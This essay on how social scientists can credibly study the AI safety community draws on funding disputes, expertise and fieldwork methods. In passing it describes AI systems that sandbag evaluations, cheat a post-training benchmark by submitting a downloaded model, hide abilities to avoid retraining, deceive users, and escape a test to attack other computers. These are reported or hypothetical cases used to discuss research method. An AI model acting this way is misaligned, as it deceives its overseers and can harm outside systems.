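| Outside critic, such as Ahmed | How money and media contacts spread ideas | Whether rival fields work in the same way |
| Gathering of critics, such as the Copenhagen workshop | Assumptions that members rarely question | Objections from people who reject the critics' own assumptions |
| Sympathetic member, such as Wiaterek | What belonging to the movement means to people in it | Pressures that the author has learned to accept |
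| Member who criticises the field, such as Cremer or Kemp | What colleagues say in private | Whether colleagues dislike the criticism or just the argument for it |
| Newcomer with no stake, such as Scott | Facts that both sides have forgotten | The influence of whoever helps first |

### The "Democratising Risk" dispute

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp worked at two of the field's best-known institutes, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they criticised what they called the techno-utopian approach to studying human extinction, which combines transhumanism, a strong form of longtermism, and the ethical theory that the best outcome has the most total well-being. They argued that few people share these beliefs and that relying on them distorts the analysis of risk. They called for the field to use a wider range of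 methods and make its policy advice more democratic.

When Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp posted *Democratising Risk* on the EA Forum, they said it was version 28. More than 20 people had reviewed the paper, and Cremer and Kemp had chosen around half of them as likely sceptics. They called it the most emotionally draining paper they had ever written, and said they had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors in disagreements over whether to publish it, whether it would cost them and their institutes funding, and whether it would upset the scholars they criticised.

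Many reviewers had argued respectfully with Cremer and Kemp and improved the paper. Others had accused them of bad intentions or poor scholarship. Cremer and Kemp said that some people, often senior scholars, told them that the field welcomed criticism and then tried to stop the paper from coming out, largely for fear of offending funders. They added that they didn't know whether the fear was justified.

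Cremer and Kemp had reason to care what funders thought. By their own count, Open Philanthropy had given Cremer's institute more than $14 million, and the technology millionaire Jaan Tallinn had co-founded Kemp's. They still published criticism that might offend these donors, which suggests they were sincere, though they could have been mistaken.

Several people with influence over funding replied on the forum. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, said he was sorry about the authors' experience and invited applications to fund in-depth critical work. A grant-maker wrote that such criticism would not count against the authors or their institutes in his decisions. Another commenter wrote that whoever had warned the authors did not speak for Open Philanthropy. The head of EA Funds, a group of grant-making funds, said it was interested in paying for critiques.

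One commenter thought the paper's weak arguments had caused most of the hostility. The commenter wrote that it covered too many subjects and often claimed there was a case against the approach without making that case. The main example was differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. The commenter asked how more than 20 reviewers could have failed to supply an argument for it. Cremer and Kemp answered that such arguments existed but lacked peer-reviewed evidence, and that they had meant to list open questions, much like a research agenda. They also thought reviewers had demanded far more proof from them than from authors with orthodox views.

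People in the thread also became suspicious. An anonymous commenter, who expected that disagreeing openly would ruin any chance of a job in effective altruism, hinted that the paper's critic was a particular Cambridge scholar using a false name. Both the scholar and the critic denied it.

### What the evidence cannot settle

The authors' testimony is good evidence that some colleagues pressed them not to publish, because the authors were there and made the claim under their own names. Outsiders can't tell how hard the colleagues pressed without seeing the reviewers' messages. One reader asked what "tried to prevent" meant, and the phrase could cover anything from a worried email to a threat.

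The funders' assurances don't show whether the senior scholars' fears were justified, because a funder that quietly avoided critics would post the same message as a tolerant one. Later observers can check the promises against the funding record, but that record alone might never settle the matter, since grant applications fail for many reasons and few people have written papers like this one. Scholars may also censor themselves because they expect punishment that would never have come, which leaves the published record one-sided even though the funder has done nothing wrong.

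Cremer and Kemp reported that the best predictor of a reviewer's hostility was how strongly that person identified with effective altruism. Loyalty would explain this pattern, but so would expertise, because committed members were the most likely to know the arguments for differential technological development and to notice that the paper left them out. The paper's 28 versions are equally ambiguous evidence, since a paper may need a lot of rewriting whether reviewers are obstructing it or it is weak.

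An experiment could separate the effect of loyalty from the effect of weak arguments. Researchers could write two short papers of equal quality, one defending the techno-utopian approach and one attacking it, with the same logical mistake in each, and send each reviewer one at random. If committed effective altruists caught the mistake much more often in the attack, while outsiders caught it equally often in both, loyalty would be affecting the effective altruists' standard of proof. If the effective altruists also caught it equally often in both, the "weak argument" explanation would look better, at least for reviewers who knew they were taking part in a study.

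The paper's own standard of proof should be examined too. To show that the approach dominated the field, Cremer and Kemp noted that two papers by the philosopher Nick Bostrom had 1,046 citations between them, while a paper proposing an alternative had 24, a comparison they called imperfect. Bostrom's papers came out in 2002 and 2013 and the alternative in 2018. By 2021, his had averaged about 39 citations a year each (1,046 citations over a combined 27 years) and the alternative had averaged eight, which reduces the gap from a factor of 44 to about five. Bostrom was still far ahead, but some of the people citing him may have disagreed with him.

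Cremer and Kemp also described the approach as an "ideal type", a simplified model that real texts and thinkers match only partly. This is a legitimate method, which historians use to study capitalism. But using it here makes the claim hard to refute, because Cremer and Kemp can treat any scholar who rejects one of the three beliefs as a variation. They could have said in advance how many of the field's most-read texts had to contain all three beliefs for the claim to hold.

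### Why a statement of identity is not enough

Many papers now include a positionality statement, in which the researchers describe their background and their relation to the subject. In the statement in *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), a study of values in AI, the researchers write that most of them identify as White Europeans and that this shapes how they rank values such as privacy and safety. They add that their academic training may make them less sensitive to values that people express in less academic ways. Readers can use such a statement to identify possible sources of bias, but they can't tell from it how much bias affected the results.

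The statement in *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026), a study of AI in museums, is more specific. The first author works among people who are broadly positive about AI, and the team recruited its first participants through professional contacts. This may have made participants more willing to admit to unapproved experiments with AI, but also more likely to say what an AI research team would value. The statement also describes what the researcher did about this problem. Readers can compare a described recruitment bias with the list of people interviewed, which they can't do with a nationality.

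A social scientist's self-description doesn't establish whether their research was careful. Identity doesn't determine opinion either, since Cremer and Kemp criticised a field they belonged to. *Abstracted Away* (2026), a paper on AI research communities, cites analyses suggesting that authors' reflective statements explain too little about how their position affected their results. Allison Pugh and Sarah Mosseri, in the collection edited by Jerolmack and colleagues, defend reflexivity as a better route to credibility than sharing raw data. They may be right about confidential interviews, but the reflection has to cover particular decisions, such as whom to leave out and which quotations to use.

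Researchers can measure part of the effect of a social scientist's opinions. Suppose a critic and a sympathiser separately read the same 40 anonymous interviews and mark each one in which someone adopts a belief mainly because a respected colleague holds it. The critic marks 22 and the sympathiser marks 10. The study should report that between 25% and 55% of interviewees deferred in this way, depending on who read the interviews. If the totals were 16 and 15 and the readers had marked nearly the same interviews, their opinions would have made little difference to the marking, though they could still have affected the choice of interviewees.

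### Funding, teams and opponents

Disclosing who paid for a study takes little effort, and everyone should do it, including critics. A grant from Coefficient Giving could make a scholar reluctant to criticise AI safety. It could also be awkward to present an admiring paper at a workshop whose grant was for examining the movement critically, as the workshop had promised to do. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a forum post, raises the concern that concentrated funding could capture the field's thinking. It adds that governments and other foundations are starting to pay for AI safety, which could weaken the effect. Its author doesn't know what rules Coefficient Giving has on conflicts of interest.

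Social scientists usually disclose only funding they have already received, but the scholars who tried to stop the publication of "Democratising Risk" were reportedly worried about future grants. A fuller disclosure would also cover whether the social scientist has applied, or expects to apply, for funding from an organisation she writes about, and whether any funder saw a draft.

Mixed teams can catch assumptions that one person would miss, if their members disagree on the point at issue. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) asked experts how research on people fits into AI safety and ethics. Its team combined quantitative and qualitative researchers, three of whom also engage with technical AI safety. But all of them have done research on people, so they all have an interest in concluding that such research is valuable. Adding someone who thought such research was a waste of time would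 have tested that conclusion better than adding another method.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a study together and agree beforehand what each possible result would mean. Cremer and Kemp came fairly close to this by seeking out sceptical reviewers, but they kept control of the text and the reviewers did not help choose the evidence. An adversarial collaboration on the AI safety community might pair Ahmed with a member who thinks the community is intellectually diverse. They would agree on whom to interview and what counts as disagreement, analyse the answers separately, and publish both interpretations if they still differed.

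This approach would be slow, and the most committed people on each side might refuse. Some critics would feel that they were making the community look respectable, and some members would expect to be treated unfairly. The pair might also settle on a dull question because it was the only one they could agree on. The approach suits narrow questions, such as whether grant-makers penalize critical proposals, better than broad ones, such as whether AI safety is an ideology.

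A social scientist working alone can write down what would make her give up her thesis before she collects the evidence. Someone who believes that AI safety is a monoculture could promise to drop the claim if members disagree about priorities as much as machine learning professors do, and someone who believes that the community welcomes criticism could do the same if experienced members privately advise newcomers against publishing criticism. Ethnographers, who often find their thesis only after months in the field, can write the note halfway through, leave a dated copy with a colleague who disagrees with them, and use only the later fieldwork as the test.

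## How much technical understanding does a credible account need?

A social scientist can decide in advance what would change her mind, but that won't help if she misunderstands the evidence. If an AI safety researcher tells her that a model "sandbagged" an evaluation, she has to know that he means it did worse than it could have, apparently on purpose, and she should also know how anyone could tell. Scholars of science have argued since the 1970s about whether someone studying a technical field needs to be able to do the technical work herself, which in this case would mean running the evaluation.

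How much a social scientist needs to know about AI safety depends on what she wants to claim. In *Actor's and Analysts' Categories in the Social Analysis of Science*, Harry Collins quotes Alan Sokal, the physicist who hoaxed a cultural studies journal, as saying that anyone who wants to explain how culture and science together shape a field must know it almost as well as its researchers do. Few sociologists know AI safety that well, and most of those who do probably used to work in it. Other scholars have treated ignorance of a field as an advantage.

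### Talking physics without doing it

Collins, who defended neutrality in his exchange with Scott, Richards and Martin, spent much of his career among physicists who search for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space from events such as colliding stars. He recalls in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) that he began interviewing them in 1972. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he went to almost every conference they held and saw more of them than of other sociologists. He couldn't do their calculations or help build their detectors, but he could discuss physics with them over dinner.

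He and his colleague Robert Evans called this interactional expertise, which means knowing a field's language well enough to discuss it with specialists without being able to do their work. People who can do the work have contributory expertise. In AI safety, someone with contributory expertise can design and run an experiment on a model, while someone with interactional expertise can ask why the experiment lacked a particular control and tell a good answer from an evasive one.

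Reading alone doesn't produce this ability. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber published a paper linking bursts of gamma rays to gravitational waves he believed he had detected years before. Collins asked people in the field about it and found that he was the only one who had read it. Weber had lost so much credibility that his colleagues ignored the paper, even though it looked respectable. A sociologist who had learned the field from its journals might have described a live controversy. Someone who learns AI safety from LessWrong could make the same mistake with a well-written post by an author whom members stopped taking seriously years ago.

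Collins tested his own expertise with an imitation game. A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, and Collins and a second physicist from the field answered them by email. Nine more gravitational-wave physicists then read the two sets of answers, with the names removed, and tried to pick out Collins. Seven said they couldn't tell, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

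The test covered only one sociologist, one physicist and seven questions. Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, a review of Collins and Evans's book *Rethinking Expertise*, points out that the test's rules banned mathematical problems, which would have exposed Collins. Collins and Evans argued that physicists don't do mathematics in meetings or when they referee papers, and that many hardly need it. The reviewer asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who said that mathematics was central to his work. The test still showed that Collins could hold a technical conversation, which is what an interviewer needs, but it didn't show that he could check a result.

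The test also did not include a less experienced outsider, so perhaps anyone well read could have passed it. Collins addressed this in 2015 by having nine people answer eight new questions. Markers gave each answer one to four points, for a maximum of 32.

| Who answered | Score from four gravitational-wave physicists | Score from two social scientists without special knowledge | Score from Collins |
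|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 | 17 | 13 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 | 28 |

The specialists rated Collins close to themselves and well above the astronomers, so the questions distinguished people who knew the field from people who knew a neighbouring one. But the groups were tiny, and the result wasn't entirely consistent. A physicist from another specialism who marked the answers later gave the gravitational-wave physicists 25 and Collins only 19. This puzzled Collins, who suspected that writing style had played a part.

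The social scientists without special knowledge gave everyone about the same score. Similarly, a sociologist who is new to AI safety and asks three people to explain an experiment may not be able to tell which of them understands it. She can't tell from their job titles either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had encountered few of the core ideas of AI safety.

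The experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried about a catastrophe. Learning the arguments may have made the others more worried, or people who found a catastrophe implausible may not have bothered to learn them. Either way, social scientists who choose a technical adviser for knowledge of AI safety will tend to get a worried one. They could consult two people who know the field but disagree about the danger.

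### What does a stranger notice?

Bruno Latour arrived at the Salk Institute, a biology laboratory in California, in 1975 knowing almost no science. He had an office beside the scientists for two years and wrote *Laboratory Life* (1979) with the sociologist Steve Woolgar. They did not think an observer needed to understand the science beforehand, and compared themselves to an anthropologist who refuses to bow to a sorcerer's knowledge. They feared that someone who learned to see the laboratory as its scientists did would stop noticing what most needed explaining, so they tried to make ordinary laboratory work look as strange as possible.

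Unfamiliarity with a field can help an observer notice its members' habits of explanation. Latour and Woolgar noticed that scientists mention social circumstances mainly to cast doubt on a claim. The claim "X observed the first optical pulsar" becomes much weaker if a rival says that X thought he saw it after three nights without sleep. A sociologist who adopts this habit breaks the symmetry principle, because she will look for social causes only where science has gone wrong.

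But scientists simplify when they talk to outsiders. *Laboratory Life* reports the opposing view of the sociologist Michael Mulkay, who thought the study of science required the active help of technically competent participants. He had compared interviews about radio astronomy conducted by a former member of a research group, by a sociologist, and by both together. The former member quickly established rapport by discussing the astronomers' everyday technical problems. When the sociologist came too, interviewees treated him as an outsider with expertise in something other than science.

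Latour later wrote in *Postmodern?* that people who used ethnography to study modern science, including himself, had adopted the most outdated version of anthropology. In that version, the observer didn't know the natives' language and described them in terms far from their own because nobody expected them to read the result. AI safety researchers will read accounts of their community, and many will object if the author has confused training a model with prompting it.

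A social scientist can learn the technical material and still get some of the benefit of ignorance. In her first month she could write down everything that puzzles her, such as why a team sums up a model's honesty in a single number. She could then learn the technical reasons and keep the questions they don't answer. Some insiders will share her puzzlement. A technical researcher in industry told the interviewers for *Studying People to Study AI* that people make up an arbitrary scale from 0 to 100 and then all treat it as the measure of what is good.

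The anthropologist Diana Forsythe learned a good deal more about her subjects' work than Latour had at first. In the 1980s and 1990s she studied laboratories that built expert systems. Staff called knowledge engineers interviewed specialists, such as doctors, and turned their answers into rules for a program to apply. *The Short Anthropological Guide to the Study of Ethical AI* (2020) quotes her warning that what people think they should do, what they say they do, and what an observer sees them do may all differ.

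Forsythe found that the engineers left much of their own work out of their descriptions of it. She connected this to a familiar fault in their programs, which could work well on problems their rules covered but fail abruptly on problems just outside them. The engineers considered the fault purely technical, but Forsythe argued that it came partly from their assumptions about knowledge, because their interviews recorded what specialists could put into words and missed much of what they took for granted.

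Forsythe needed no technical knowledge to observe in 1993 that many knowledge engineers were white, middle-class Western men. But to connect their habits with the way their programs failed, she had to understand how they turned interviews with experts into rules. *Culture in the Code* (2026) applies a similar approach to generative AI and tries to show that apparently technical problems are "irreducibly cultural and social". Forsythe's argument is more convincing because it links a particular fault to a particular practice. Some faults are just programming errors, and an author who assumes from the start that technical problems are cultural will find it hard to recognise them.

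### Matching knowledge to the claim

Three claims that a social scientist might make about AI safety show how the requirement changes.

| Claim | What she must know | How she could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One foundation provides most of a field's money. | Who paid whom, which groups pass grants on, and roughly what each project does | She counts the same money twice. |
| A team trusts an evaluation because of who designed it. | What the evaluation measures, how it can fail, and who has a good reputation | She mistakes a technical precaution for favouritism, or the reverse. |
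| An experiment doesn't support its stated conclusion. | The design, the controls, the statistics and sometimes the code | She misses a flaw, or attacks a conclusion that the paper doesn't draw. |

Tracking funding mostly requires bookkeeping. Suppose a foundation gives $2 million to an organisation, which keeps $500,000 and passes $1.5 million to smaller groups. Someone who adds up all the grants will get $3.5 million, although only $2 million left the foundation. A little technical knowledge helps with classifying grants, because a grant for "robustness" might pay for better vision in driverless cars or for stopping a chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon. Reading the proposal or asking the recipient will usually show what the grant is for.

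Explaining why a team trusts an evaluation takes interactional expertise. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by FAR.AI, describes PostTrainBench, which tests whether an AI agent can do post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. The agent gets a raw model, a fixed amount of computing power and web search, but no instructions on how to train the model. The benchmark scores only the model the agent submits, so an agent can cheat by downloading someone else's model and presenting it as its own.

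If a team ran this benchmark and threw out its three highest scores, a sociologist who didn't know about the downloading trick might conclude that the team was hiding alarming results. If she had heard of the trick but didn't know how to check for it, she might accept "the agent cheated" as an excuse for dropping any inconvenient score. With interactional expertise, she would ask to see what the agent had downloaded in those three runs, and ask whether the team had checked the low-scoring runs as carefully.

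She should also ask the people who ran the test, not just the manager who quotes it. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who studied missile guidance, found that people one step removed from making a technology were often more certain about it than its makers. Her wording matters too. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* asked people to answer from their own understanding of the world and avoid deferring to others. This is a sensible way to learn how much experts disagree, but it would hide the trust she wants to study. She could instead ask whose results they would accept without reading the methods.

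The team may reject the sociologist's explanation and say that it trusts the evaluation because the evaluation is good. Richard Garwin, Weber's most influential critic, made a similar objection to Collins, telling him that science advances through instruments and published results, not gossip. Collins answered that Garwin didn't understand his own world. Collins admits that he had never noticed himself overruling the people he studied in this way, and that he had no fully worked-out justification for it. The sociologist would have better grounds for overruling the team if it had doubted an equally good evaluation by strangers. But to know that the two evaluations were equally good, she would have to understand both.

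Sokal's demand is about right for the claim about an experiment. Suppose a paper reports that a model solved 60% of a set of hacking problems, but only 30% after reading that its developers would retrain any model that did well. The paper concludes that the model hid its ability to avoid retraining. A careful critic would ask how the model scores after reading an equally long warning about electricity prices. If it scores 35%, then 25 of the 30 percentage points probably have little to do with retraining.

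Someone with interactional expertise could think of this control, since AI safety researchers often argue about controls. Running it, or discovering that the scoring program counted every refusal as a wrong answer, requires contributory expertise. A sociologist who can't do these things can work with someone who can, and state in print what that person checked. Otherwise she can report that AI safety researchers dispute the conclusion, which is a different claim and much easier to support.

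Collins noticed that his colleagues also changed their standards from case to case. When industry scientists said genetically modified crops were safe to plant, social analysts replied that the controversy was still open. But when the American government said scientists disagreed about global warming, the analysts replied that the question was settled. Both replies might be correct, but Collins suspected some analysts chose whichever one suited their politics. A scholar who calls AI catastrophe too disputed to guide policy should check whether she accepts policies on other subjects based on equally disputed claims.

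He suggested looking at where a controversy came from. He thought people could tell without knowing any biology that the alarm about the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine was not a real scientific controversy, because a doctor had raised it at a press conference without scientific evidence to support it. But someone had to understand the doctor's published results to know that they contained no such evidence. A sociologist may find reasons to suspect a claim about AI by looking at where it came from, but that can't replace reading the experiment.

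### Sociologists who read the experiments

*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper on the programme of the American Sociological Association's August 2026 meeting, studies technical experiments. It examines how AI safety researchers make the risk of rogue AI tangible, and identifies four devices: behavioural signatures, microcosms, existence proofs and stress tests. In ordinary usage, a behavioural signature is conduct that reveals a hidden property, a microcosm is a small setting that represents a larger one, an existence proof shows that something can happen, and a stress test puts a system under pressure to see whether it fails.

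Sociologists need enough technical understanding to tell whether an experiment shows that a behavior is possible or measures how common it is. If a model deceives its user in one run out of 1,000, the experiment proves that such deception is possible. A critic who objects that the other 999 runs were honest misunderstands the result, as does a researcher who cites it as evidence that models usually deceive people.

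The paper also maps who publishes with whom, and finds that researchers with mixed credentials connect universities with companies. A third part analyses job advertisements to see how organisations describe themselves and the people they want while the nature of the work is unsettled. Both tasks need less technical knowledge than the experiments do. The paper concludes that AI safety is "a space between fields", where universities, companies, non-profits and governments can trade and collaborate. It treats the field's contradictions and ambiguities as productive rather than as signs of immaturity or deception.

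The team selected its experiments and publications for the purpose, so the paper can show how the four devices work but not how common they are in AI safety. The claim about ambiguity is also hard to establish from texts alone. A company and a non-profit may work together on making a model "safe" when the company means that it passes the tests and the non-profit means that it won't escape human control. The ambiguity helps them collaborate, but it may also let the company release a model that the non-profit considers dangerous. To show that the ambiguity was productive, a sociologist would need to find out what each side thought it had agreed to and what happened when they compared their understandings.

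### How does the field receive research on people?

Sociologists might like *A World in which AI Evaluates AI* more than the people whose experiments it discusses would. *Studying People to Study AI* gives some evidence of what those people think of research that collects data directly from humans. Its team surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Among those surveyed, 32 did mainly technical work, 26 studied AI together with its social setting, 25 worked on governance, and 10 worked on ethical and other normative questions.

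Across the disciplines, respondents valued research on people more than they practised it. They rated how useful various methods would be for studying four risks, including human extinction and the loss of skills. In the baseline case of the statistical model, sociotechnical researchers rated methods that involve people 0.74 points higher than methods that don't, while technical researchers rated them 0.42 points higher. In all groups, this preference was weaker for future risks such as extinction. Technical researchers collaborated least with other disciplines.

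The interviews suggest why some researchers resist qualitative research. One technical researcher thought qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers. Another, in a highly theoretical group, feared that if she studied people, her colleagues would think she was doing "'woman' research" and was there only because she was a woman. A sociotechnical researcher blamed the resistance on an obsession with scale, and said careful work with only 10 people can still teach a lot.

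Respondents rated lack of time as a bigger barrier than doubts about whether such research is useful or robust, with averages of 2.6 and 1.2 on a scale from zero to four. Money was also an obstacle. One interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000, while another had dropped a neuroscience study of people using AI that would have cost $300,000.

The team recruited mainly through a conference on safe and ethical AI, and 10 of the 17 interviewees had done research on people or something close to it. The most hostile researchers probably didn't take part, so the field may be less welcoming than these results suggest. The questions also concerned research on how AI affects people. A researcher who is happy for someone to run an experiment on chatbot users may be much less willing to let an anthropologist sit in on her team's meetings.

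A social scientist who expects technical readers may be tempted to add a hasty questionnaire with 200 respondents to her 15 interviews, which might make the study look more rigorous without making it so. *Studying People to Study AI* warns against a similar practice it calls "human-washing", in which researchers include human subjects superficially to make their work look valid.

### Why the knowledge ages

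By 2015 Collins went to only about one physics meeting a year, and his second imitation game showed that some of his knowledge was out of date. One question asked what sources of noise physicists could reduce by building a detector underground. Collins thought the main problem was wind, which changes the density of the air and so its gravitational pull on the detector's mirrors. He marked the physicists down for saying something else. He would have been right a decade earlier, but physicists had since found that tiny seismic ripples in the ground mattered much more.

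He thought a short conversation could repair gaps like this one. He found it harder to keep up with the people. In September 2015, when a detector picked up what turned out to be the first confirmed gravitational wave, he saved 104 emails from two days of discussion. They came from 45 people, and he roughly knew 20 of them. A few years earlier he would have known about 40. Without knowing who had written an email and why, he often couldn't tell how seriously to take it.

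Anyone who leaves the AI safety community to write a book about it will find their knowledge going out of date, probably quickly, because new models appear every few months and people often change employers. A social scientist who comes back after two years may still know the vocabulary but not whose warnings people have learned to discount.

Publication adds a further delay. Taillandier's interviews from 2016 to 2021 appeared in a 2025 article. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, draws on interviews from 2021 and 2023. Its list of interviewees gives the year of each interview, so readers can tell whether an opinion came before or after ChatGPT's release. *Big Picture AI Safety* similarly states that its interviews represent what people thought at the time.

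Faster journals would solve only part of the problem. Bareis and colleagues searched for papers on existential risk in September 2024 and submitted their review in August 2025. The journal accepted it about three months later and published it in 2026. Most of the delay came before submission, while the team was reading and writing. Careful fieldwork takes even longer.

Technical measurements also change meaning as benchmarks get harder. Maksym Andriushchenko, who presented PostTrainBench in Seoul, said that earlier benchmarks of AI research used small models and simple tasks and gave the agent much more help. An ethnographer who wrote that AI agents did well "at AI research" on one of those benchmarks should name the benchmark, because a reader in 2026 will have a harder test in mind.

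### Beliefs that were speculative at the time

AI has progressed fast enough to change how readers should interpret some older descriptions of the AI safety community. The writer Benjamin Todd, who expected faster progress than most people did, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They had reached 94% by September, as Todd reported in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). An interviewee who said in 2019 that machines would soon do expert mathematics may have been described as holding speculative beliefs, and readers may now question that label.

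A social scientist who calls a belief "speculative" should say whether she means that it went beyond the evidence of its time, that most experts rejected it, or that it was fanciful. Later events don't change whether the first two descriptions were true in 2019, but they can make the third look foolish. Many people in the community also held several beliefs together, and later events have supported some more than others.

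| Belief stated in 2019 | What has happened since | A fair description now |
|---|---|---|
| AI will solve very hard mathematics problems. | Models scored 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026. | A forecast that came true |
| AI agents will break out of a test and attack other computers. | OpenAI's agents did this to Hugging Face, as the company revealed in July 2026. | A possibility then and a documented event now |
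| AI will carry out AI research by itself. | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all name this in their safety frameworks, and researchers have built benchmarks for it. | A risk that companies now track, with the date and benchmark stated |
| AI will cause human extinction. | It hasn't happened, and success at mathematics doesn't show that it will. | A prediction that nobody has been able to test |

A scholar who republishes old interviews should leave the quotations unchanged and revise her own words around them. "He held the speculative belief that AI would master mathematics" could become "In 2019, when no AI system could do this, he expected AI to master mathematics." She should also avoid making his prediction look more accurate than it was. If he expected this by 2022, or from a completely different kind of system, the interview should still show that he was partly wrong.

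A sociological explanation of members' beliefs about AI can be correct even if those beliefs turn out to be true, though some members may argue otherwise. People can pick up correct forecasts from their friends as well as wrong ones. Suppose interviews from 2019 show that 20 of 30 people began to expect rapid progress after moving into a house where everyone else already expected it. The models' later success doesn't change how those 20 came to their view.

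Technical progress does undermine a lazier explanation, which says that nothing supported the belief and only social pressure could have sustained it. A social scientist who wrote this has to check what evidence people had in 2019. If they pointed to how steadily language models improved as companies made them larger, she overlooked a reason that now looks stronger. If the only reason they could give was that clever people agreed with them, her explanation still stands, even though the forecast came true.

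Progress in AI also lets her test the explanation. In 2019, a computer scientist with no friends in the AI safety community had little reason to expect AI to master mathematics soon. By late 2026, that scientist could read the results directly. If people are now persuaded by the evidence, friendship with members should predict belief in AI's mathematical ability much less well than it did in 2019. It might still predict belief in AI catastrophe just as well, because the mathematics results don't settle that question.
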